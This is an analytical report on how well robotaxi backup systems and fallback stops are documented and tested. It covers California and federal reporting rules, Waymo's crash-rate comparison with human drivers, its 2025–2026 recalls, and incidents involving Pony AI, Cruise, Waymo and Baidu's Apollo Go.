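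The California DMV can still ask a company about a particular system failure, including one in a driverless car, but it first has to learn about the failure, perhaps from a police officer or an online video. Companies applying for a deployment permit must also explain to the DMV how their cars will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure. The explanation has to cover moving away from active lanes where practicable, and the systems that keep the car going until it reaches a suitable place. The DMV's regular reports, however, won't show how often these plans work.

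A failover that preserves all the car's abilities falls outside the state's definition because the car can still drive reliably and has lost only its protection against the next fault. Regulators elsewhere have considered whether companies should report such a loss. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarizes a proposal to revise United Nations guidance on system failures, including its wording on "loss of redundancy". If companies had to count every such loss, regulators would know how many faults the backups had to handle, which is the most useful figure now missing.

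### Stops in traffic without a cause

Companies have to report immobilizations, in which a driverless car is stuck in an active lane until someone retrieves it or drives it, either in person or remotely. Before 2026, the DMV knew about such stops only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's transportation authority described unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. Most of the known stops happened late at night, so the authority thought the public reported only a fraction of them.

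Companies now have to report where and when each immobilization happened, which car was involved, what the speed limit was, how many minutes the car was stopped and how it left the lane. They must also report whether it blocked emergency vehicles, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. During the consultation on the rules, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, supported adding such details.

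However, the California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has no field for the cause, and the rule doesn't require one. A failed steering motor could produce the same entry as a traffic cone placed on the hood, which activists did to robotaxis in 2023. California collects cause codes for cars with a person ready to drive, but not for stranded driverless cars.

The form does have a space for a narrative, which may sometimes reveal the cause. Companies must fill it in only if they choose the code "other", which applies when the car hasn't blocked emergency vehicles, stopped on tracks, interfered with an emergency or become stuck close to another of the company's cars. Many ordinary stops should fall under this code. Companies don't have to write a narrative for the most disruptive stops, such as when a car stops in front of a fire station.

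Researchers could get some clues from the other fields, though none is as good as a cause code. If an employee drives the car away, its steering and brakes probably still work, so the fault was more likely in its sensors, computers or software. If the car has to be towed, a mechanical or power failure is more plausible. A car that gets stuck three times in a month may have an intermittent fault, while twenty cars stopping within a few minutes suggests a shared cause. Companies also have to mark cases in which several of their cars block a lane within 50 meters of one another, as happened in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut.

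The definition also excludes many stops. A robotaxi that loses a computer and pulls onto the shoulder, as its designers may have intended, doesn't count because it isn't in an active lane. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives off on a remote assistant's advice doesn't seem to count either, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. But the form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways to clear the lane, so some companies may include such stops and others may not.

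The immobilization reports could still provide a useful rate because companies must now report their mileage too. For example, a fleet that drove 15 million miles in a quarter and had 150 immobilizations would average one per 100,000 miles. A rising rate would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show whether parts were failing more often, backups were working less well, or the cars were encountering more situations their software couldn't handle.

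### Hard braking

Companies that test cars must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has a field for the type of object that triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object".

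That option could help identify false alarms, including braking caused by a faulty sensor. But it wouldn't reveal a fallback stop at a moderate 3 meters per second squared, which is below the threshold. The rule also doesn't apply to cars in regular service, so Waymo doesn't have to report hard braking on its ordinary passenger trips in California.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies throughout the United States to report crashes involving automated driving systems, under an order it last amended in June 2025. California now requires copies of the same reports and will keep requiring them even if NHTSA withdraws its order.

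The California State Assembly says companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before its June 2026 hearing. Since 2021, they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, including seven serious and 183 minor. California had the most crashes, with 1,352, followed by Arizona with 435 and Texas with 237. These totals mainly reflect where the cars drive, so they don't show that California's cars are more dangerous.

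A hardware fault can enter this record only if the car crashes. The company reports its hardware and software versions and describes the crash, but a version number doesn't show whether a part had failed. If a robotaxi stopped in its lane after losing a computer and another driver hit it from behind, the crash might look like an ordinary rear-end collision. According to a study cited in the Assembly's paper, rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022.

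The federal form covers automation that was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. It might therefore not cover a car that made a fallback stop, shut down its driving system and was hit ten minutes later, even though the stop put it in danger.

The California DMV can ask a company for the status of a car's sensors and its steering and braking commands in the 30 seconds before a collision. Each car must have a separate recorder for its sensor data, and the company must keep the data for three years. Investigators could use this data to look for the cause of a crash, such as a camera that stopped working or a command that arrived late. But the DMV requests the data case by case, and the data doesn't cover faults that ended without a crash.

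### Waymo compared with human drivers

Crash counts are more useful alongside mileage, which federal rules don't require companies to report. Only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers.

The IIHS researchers had to make the crashes comparable before calculating a rate. Companies have reported events as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicate reports and events that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation on. That left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, and they judged that a typical person would have reported 22 percent of them to the police. They always counted a crash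 in that group if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, and its rate of crashes involving no other vehicle was 85 percent lower. Its overall rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small.

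IIHS's summary doesn't include margins of error, but the crash count allows a rough estimate. If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 is consistent with a long-run average of about 49 to 82 at 95 percent confidence, which would put the overall reduction between about 59 and 75 percent. The range accounts for chance but not for mistakes in deciding which crashes a person would have reported. Only large mistakes of that kind would change the conclusion. If the researchers had wrongly excluded 20 of Waymo's crashes, its rate would still be 58 percent below the human one.

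*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's own, higher figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The two figures don't conflict because they cover different kinds of crash. The IIHS result is better evidence because the researchers are independent of Waymo, but it is older. Its 50 million miles are less than a quarter of the distance Waymo had driven by March 2026. They were driven before the sixth-generation cars, which have fewer sensors, began driverless service, and before Waymo carried passengers on freeways in large numbers.

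### Why backups can't take all the credit

A robotaxi can crash less often than human drivers for many reasons unrelated to its backup systems. It doesn't drink, fall asleep or look at a phone. It can watch in every direction at once, and its operator can keep it off difficult roads or call it back in bad weather.

A rough calculation shows that the crash rate depends little on the backups. Suppose a car's computer fails once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier reliability example, and the fleet averages 15 miles per hour. Over 50 million miles, the fleet would have about 333 computer failures. Suppose also that one in ten of those failures would cause a police-reportable crash if no backup took over, and that Waymo's 64 crashes all had other causes.

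| Backup computer | Failures left uncovered | Added crashes | Total crashes | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 33 | 97 | 51% lower |
| Works 90% of the time | 33 | 3 | 67 | 66% lower |
| Works 99% of the time | 3 | 0.3 | 64 | 68% lower |

With these inputs, a fleet with no backup computers would still crash about half as often as human drivers. Backups that work 99 percent of the time would prevent three more crashes than backups that work 90 percent of the time, but chance alone typically moves a count of 64 crashes by about eight, so you can't tell from the crash rate which kind a fleet has. The inputs are invented, but the result would be similar for any fault that is rare compared with ordinary traffic conflicts.

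The low rate of single-vehicle crashes is slightly better evidence. A car that loses its steering or its only working computer may well run off the road or hit a parked car or a pole. If Waymo's cars often lost control, their single-vehicle crash rate would probably be higher. But people also have many of these crashes when they are drunk, tired or speeding, so part of the 85 percent reduction is unrelated to hardware. The figure suggests that hardware failures seldom cause crashes, but it doesn't show whether that is because parts rarely fail or because the backups work when they do. Finding out would take a count of faults and their outcomes, which none of these public records provides.

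### What the recalls were about

When a manufacturer decides that a group of vehicles has a safety defect, it must file a report with NHTSA describing the problem, the number of vehicles and the remedy. Robotaxi recalls usually don't require a garage visit, because the company owns the fleet and can change the software or operating area remotely.

Waymo made five such recalls between December 2025 and November 2026:

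| Recall | What the cars did | What it suggests about the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | The remedy was a software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed down for floodwater but might not stop | The car in the reported incident had detected the water |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Entered closed freeway work zones and drove at speed | NHTSA classed the component as software |
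| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Drove into closed lanes | The interim remedy was to stop using freeways |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped when an officer directed traffic | Reports describe a behavior problem |

All five concern behavior with parts that were apparently working. None concerns failed hardware or a backup that didn't take over.

Waymo's flood recall involved a problem that duplicate sensors or computers would presumably not have solved. In April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding.

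The school bus problem was similar. The cars stopped or began to stop for the bus but then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In most such cases, the car must have detected the bus well enough to stop for it.

The cause is a little less clear in the freeway recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says a car might enter a construction zone because it gives too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or because it fails to recognize the zone. A poor sensor reading could in principle cause the second problem, but Waymo doesn't blame a broken sensor, and NHTSA (2026) listed the affected component as self-driving software. The incidents happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction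 zones*.

A similar problem arose in the autumn. Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers. None caused a collision or injury. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported, and Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide. On November 20, Waymo announced the recalls for closed lanes and manual traffic control together, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

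The five recalls aren't a complete list for the industry. Zoox recalled its software several times in 2025, also for behavior problems, including unexpected hard braking and misjudging another car's path. An earlier recall resulted from a flaw in the fault-handling system. Pony AI recalled three test cars after the 2021 crash in which a false alarm shut down the driving system.

The pattern is good evidence that performance limitations are a serious problem for robotaxis, and that more copies of the same hardware wouldn't have solved the problems in these five recalls. It is much weaker evidence that hardware failures are rare, because a recall is meant for a defect in a group of cars, such as a bad design or a faulty batch of parts. If steering motors wear out one at a time and the backups work, the operator can replace the motors at its depot without a recall. A defect in a Jaguar's original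 brakes might also lead to a recall by Jaguar instead of Waymo, whose filings cover its driving system.

### Why recalls can't give a failure rate

The number of cars in a recall is the number that may share a defect, not the number that failed. In the flood recall, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of 3,791 driving systems had the defect, but its chronology describes only one car meeting a flooded road. Most of the others had probably never encountered a flood. The later recalls covered 3,871 and then 4,488 cars, an increase that reflects the size of the fleet more than the danger.

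Incident counts aren't enough either. The 11 closed-lane incidents happened over 40 days, which would be one for about every 16,000 days a car was in service if all 4,488 cars had been in service every day. But the cars spent only part of their time on freeways and passed closed lanes on only some freeway trips. The useful rate would be incidents per closed lane encountered, and the published counts don't include the closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

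Whether a company files a recall also depends on its judgment. Waymo's safety board decided on the flood recall four days after the incident. Another company might investigate for months, or conclude that a single event didn't amount to a defect. A company with five recalls could therefore have worse cars than one with none, or it could have more cars, more miles or a lower threshold for filing.

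## Incidents in which backups or fallback stops were tested on the road

Fleet records rarely include causes, but a few incidents attracted enough attention for companies, regulators or reporters to explain them. The table compares five of these incidents on four points.

| Incident | What failed | Was there a spare? | What the cars did | Who established the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony AI, Fremont, October 2021 | A self-check raised a false alarm | None took over | Rolled on without control and hit a sign | Pony AI |
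| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Software misjudged a collision | A camera showed the victim, but the software didn't use it | Stopped, then dragged a pedestrian | Cruise and engineers it hired |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | City power, then overloaded remote assistance | Cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops | Many waited in the road | Waymo |
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | "System failure", according to police | Not known | Stopped in traffic, some on elevated roads | No published finding |
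| Waymo, San Francisco, July 2026 | Batteries ran out of charge | None reported | Stopped in traffic | Press reports |

No part is known to have broken in any of these cars, though the Wuhan case remains unexplained. The incidents are therefore poor tests of spare computers, motors and brakes. They show much more about how a car's software triggers a stop and what happens when many cars stop at once.

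### A false alarm in Fremont

On October 28, 2021, the driving system of a Pony AI test car shut down in Fremont, California. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt.

Pony AI explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). One of the car's self-checks compared location data that should have matched. It wrongly treated a tiny rounding difference as a location error and shut down the whole driving system.

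Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately. In many programming languages, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a check for exactly 0.3 will fail. Programmers usually avoid this by allowing a small tolerance, such as a centimeter for a car's position.

Pony AI corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected cars the next day. The more serious weakness was the car's response to the alarm. In the filing, Pony AI says the car's momentum carried it into the sign, and does not mention a backup taking over or any attempt to brake. By Stolte and colleagues' definitions, the car failed unsafely even though all its hardware worked.

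Even a very simple backup might have prevented the crash. The filing doesn't give the car's speed, but at 15 miles per hour it would have traveled about 17 meters in two and a half seconds. Braking at a moderate 3 meters per second squared would have stopped it in less than half that distance. An identical second computer might not have helped, because it could have run the same check on the same numbers and shut down too. The beta factor measures this kind of shared failure.

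The explanation comes from Pony AI, but regulators did put pressure on the company. California suspended its driverless testing permit in December 2021, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database. NHTSA asked for the recall in February 2022 and called it the first recall of an automated driving system.

### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

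Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released a redacted copy of the analysis, which gives this sequence:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane while the car was still 21.5 feet short of the point of impact |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian for the last time |
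| −0.25 | The software commanded braking and steering because something occupied the road ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software registered a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a fault response |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good |

Because the software got the point of impact wrong and classified the crash as a side collision, the car tried to pull over. After a frontal collision like this one, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed still. The software had also failed to keep track of the pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this classification error didn't affect the car's response, because it treated any struck object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a person.

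The software located the impact using object tracks from just before it happened. The lidars that supported this tracking could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Having different kinds of sensors did not help, because the decision to move didn't use the crucial information from this camera.

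A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was trying to go, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. With a correct map, it might have stayed where it first stopped.

Exponent found no sign that a software fault or a failure in the sensors, computers, steering or brakes had contributed to the crash. Koopman (2024) stresses in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this doesn't mean the design was sound. The car had a performance limitation, and its fallback maneuver made the consequences worse.

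#### How a fault check limited the harm

The fault response that finally stopped the car was part of a graded system. Cruise sorted faults into five degraded states:

| State | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full ability, with a harmless hidden fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Able to drive and perform a fallback, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, then return for repair |
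| 3 | Reduced performance that puts driving or fallback at risk | Pull over somewhere safe |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Use the secondary system to slow down and steer away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stop quickly in the lane |

Cruise's table is more explicit than anything Waymo or Zoox has published about choosing between finishing a trip and stopping. But it gives no numerical thresholds, and it describes how Cruise intended its cars to behave without reporting how often they did so.

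During the crash, the woman's body resisted the car's movement and made its wheels turn at different speeds. The car treated the mismatch as a fault in its ability to move and began to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. This mistaken diagnosis prevented worse injuries in San Francisco, but a check that found a nonexistent fault in Fremont caused a crash.

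Koopman points out that the car stopped gradually, although Exponent calls the response an immediate stop. If the car was still moving at its peak speed of 7.7 miles per hour when the response began, it slowed at about 1.1 meters per second squared. Braking at 6 meters per second squared would have stopped it in just over half a second instead of three seconds.

#### Whether the car should have waited

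Remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, according to Koopman. They could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for a person's judgment after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. That seems right when the car may have hit a pedestrian, because a few seconds of delay would do little harm compared with what moving might do. It would be a bad general rule for other faults, since a car with a failing computer in a freeway lane might be able to steer for only a few more seconds.

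Koopman and Exponent differ more over the first impact. Exponent calculated that to avoid the woman, the robotaxi had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the danger was visible earlier. The car had tracked her into the next lane, and 4.8 seconds before its own impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it kept speeding up. His criticism is fair, because a car that slows down when it detects danger in the next lane needs a less drastic reaction later.

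#### How often it could happen again

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise blamed the collision-detection software in 950 driving systems and wrote that its updated software would have kept the car still. NHTSA, which was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, repeats the company's description of the defect in its investigation document. The best public account of the cause therefore depends on Cruise's data and on engineers Cruise paid, although many of their findings were unflattering to the company.

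Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fortune (2023). Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles would be 39 percent at a rate of one per 10 million miles and 5 percent at one per 100 million. The crash is about eight times as likely at the higher rate, but a single event isn't enough to establish the rate.

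### A power cut and a queue for remote help

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross intersections, while others stopped in the middle of them.

The cars could still drive. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests as an extra precaution when its fleet was smaller.

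Asking a remote worker for confirmation works well when one signal fails, because the car waits only a short time. In a blackout, hundreds of cars may ask at once. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one waits ten minutes for an answer. The waiting cars also block traffic, which can create new situations that need human advice.

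Waymo confirmed that a spike in requests had created a backlog and delayed responses. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how large an outage the system could handle.

Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. SFCTA describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number apparently counts stops rather than cars. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the local fleet at 800 to 1,000, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

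People had to retrieve cars by hand after at least 63 of the stops, or about 4 percent. Only those cases would clearly count as immobilizations under California's newer reporting rule. The shorter stops could still be dangerous. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is useful evidence that their onboard software could usually handle them. The success rate is unknown, however, because Waymo didn't publish the number of attempts, and some cars may have stopped because of traffic rather than a signal.

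#### Whether waiting in the road is a safe stop

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the standard definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum level of safety. He says a system that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. Level 3 is an awkward fit, because it requires someone ready to take over the driving and Waymo's remote assistants only advise. But Smith identifies a real gap, since a car waiting for an answer has neither continued its trip nor completed a fallback to a safe place.

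The cars could probably have done better. Later in the outage, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to its depots in waves. A car that can park on instruction could also be programmed to find a parking space if nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds, unless it is already boxed in. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so Waymo may have needed to free them in a particular order.

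To reduce requests for remote assistance, Waymo can now notify its fleet of a regional outage so that cars cross dark intersections without asking for help (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue of requests, but a power cut can also disable mobile phone towers. If the warning depends on the same network as remote assistance, one network failure could cut off both. The safest design would let the car recognize a blackout from several dark signals in a row and act without any message.

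The problem also affected Waymo's phone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

### A fleet that stopped in Wuhan

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, later put it at about 80 to 100.

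Some cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers had no easy way to leave. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes passenger Lu Guanggu's account of a 20-minute journey that took nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic beside him.

Videos showed other drivers rear-ending some of the stopped robotaxis, and 凤凰网 reported several collisions in which the driver behind couldn't avoid the robotaxi in time. Police reported no injuries. The robotaxis had reached a stable stop but were still a danger to other road users.

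#### Two explanations, and no official finding

In their notice, the police preliminarily judged the cause to be a system failure and said the investigation was continuing. "System failure" could mean a bug in the cars, a server breakdown, a lost network connection or a combination of these.

According to 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped them where they were. An automated message in Lu's car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was more likely than a driving software failure, since many cars had stopped at once.

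The timing strongly suggests a shared cause, but it doesn't prove that the network was at fault. A faulty software update or a bad instruction from a server could also stop many cars at once. Customer service agents and automated messages may repeat the company's first guess.

On April 2, a Wuhan transport official said that the authorities would publish their findings, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). By early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had fixed. The accounts from July and September cite no official finding either, so the lost cloud connection remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

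Lu said his car left the main carriageway after the emergency call system finally responded. If so, the car could still steer and drive, at least by then, and might have been able to leave the road much earlier. One passenger's account can't establish what happened in 100 cars, but his is consistent with a stopping rule having immobilized them, rather than broken steering or brakes.

If the press explanation is right, spare equipment in the cars would have offered only limited protection. Two modems on different mobile networks can keep a car connected when one network fails, but not when the server they both rely on fails. Baidu could duplicate the server, but a shared software bug might disable both copies.

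A better stopping rule would help regardless of what caused the loss of contact. A car whose sensors and steering still work could continue to the next safe place to park, or perhaps finish a short trip. If 100 cars stop in their lanes at once, they can block the workers who come to move them, though a single stopped car may be tolerable on a quiet street.

#### The freeze and the new standard

A few weeks after the stoppage, China suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide, according to Gioino, who cites Bloomberg. Companies couldn't enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the authorizations were in force again by July 23.

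Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan for about four months and returned to some outer districts in August. Passengers in one district completed trips, while those in another could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. On August 18 the company updated its user agreement to list network failures, lost communications and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept, but this does not protect other drivers who come upon a stopped car.

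China was also preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems. The government had published a draft for comment in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, and drafters completed the version for final approval on June 16. According to 凤凰网, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the standard requires the car's onboard system to carry out a reasonable control strategy rather than leave the problem to remote assistants.

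This requirement addresses the weakness described in the press accounts, and it would also be relevant to San Francisco's queue for remote help. Its effect will depend on what counts as reasonable, since a car that loses its connection and brakes in its lane has arguably used an onboard strategy. To prevent a repeat of the Wuhan incident, regulators would need to test whether the car can reach a suitable stopping place, including when many cars lose contact at the same time.

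### Empty batteries after the fireworks

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). No one was injured. ALT 98.7 FM's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) gives the number that ran out of charge only as "several".

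The road closures and heavy traffic explain why the cars were stuck, but probably not why their batteries were so low. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) includes witness accounts of waits of up to 20 minutes. If a stationary car uses 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, it would use one kilowatt-hour in that time, enough for about three miles of driving. Even three hours would use only about 30 miles of range. The cars that ran out had therefore probably entered the area with little charge or been stuck much longer than 20 minutes.

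Keeping power in reserve would have helped, but a second battery that drains alongside the first would not have. Before the show, Waymo could have kept cars with less than 50 miles of range out of the area. A car running low in gridlock could also move to the curb at the first opportunity and turn off equipment it doesn't need. Press reports don't establish whether any of the cars tried this.

Waymo employees and local authorities took several hours to clear the cars, according to Trock. KQED reported that more than 30 had become stuck in the only parking area for the show, so even cars outside the traffic lanes were in the way. Afterward, Mayor Daniel Lurie called on regulators and robotaxi companies to adapt, and argued that the cars must also perform reliably in extraordinary conditions.

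These conditions were easier to predict than a blackout, because the city had sponsored the fireworks show and large crowds leave such events at about the same time. The incident is stronger evidence of poor fleet planning than of a weakness in the cars' backup hardware.

### Backups that worked

The public record contains few clear successes. The best is Dmitri Dolgov's example of a Waymo that drove to its depot with a branch blocking a sensor. None of these companies has given a comparable public account of a driverless robotaxi that lost a main computer, steering motor or brake pump and safely finished its trip on the backup.

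Exponent's investigation of the Cruise crash found an earlier sensor warning that had worked as intended. At 4:33 on the morning of the crash, the same robotaxi signaled that its right front camera needed recalibration. Technicians cleaned the sensor, ran calibration tests and closed the work order before noon. Exponent found no connection with the crash that night. The warning did not involve a failover, and the public learned of it only because the car later injured someone.

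Successful failovers are easy to miss. If a spare computer takes over in a tenth of a second, the passenger may notice nothing, and nobody outside the car has a reason to film it. The rules described earlier seldom require the company to report the switch. The company also has little reason to announce that a computer failed with a passenger aboard, because the news might frighten customers and help competitors estimate how often its parts break.

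This selection can make backups with very different failure rates look alike. Suppose 1,000 computers fail in a year, and the public hears about every failed takeover by a spare but only one success. If 10 takeovers fail, failures make up 91 percent of the known cases. If 100 fail, ten times as many, they make up 99 percent.

Individual incidents are more useful for testing assumptions than for estimating rates. The Fremont crash shows that shutting down a driving system can be more dangerous than the fault it reports, and the Cruise crash shows that pulling over does not always reduce risk. The San Francisco blackout shows that cars with separate computers can still depend on the same small group of people.

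These incidents are much weaker evidence about which company has the best backups. Waymo appears twice in the table and Zoox not at all, but Waymo has far more cars on the road and operates many of them in San Francisco, where reporters and city officials watch robotaxis closely. A fair comparison would need the number of faults in each fleet, including those that passengers never noticed.
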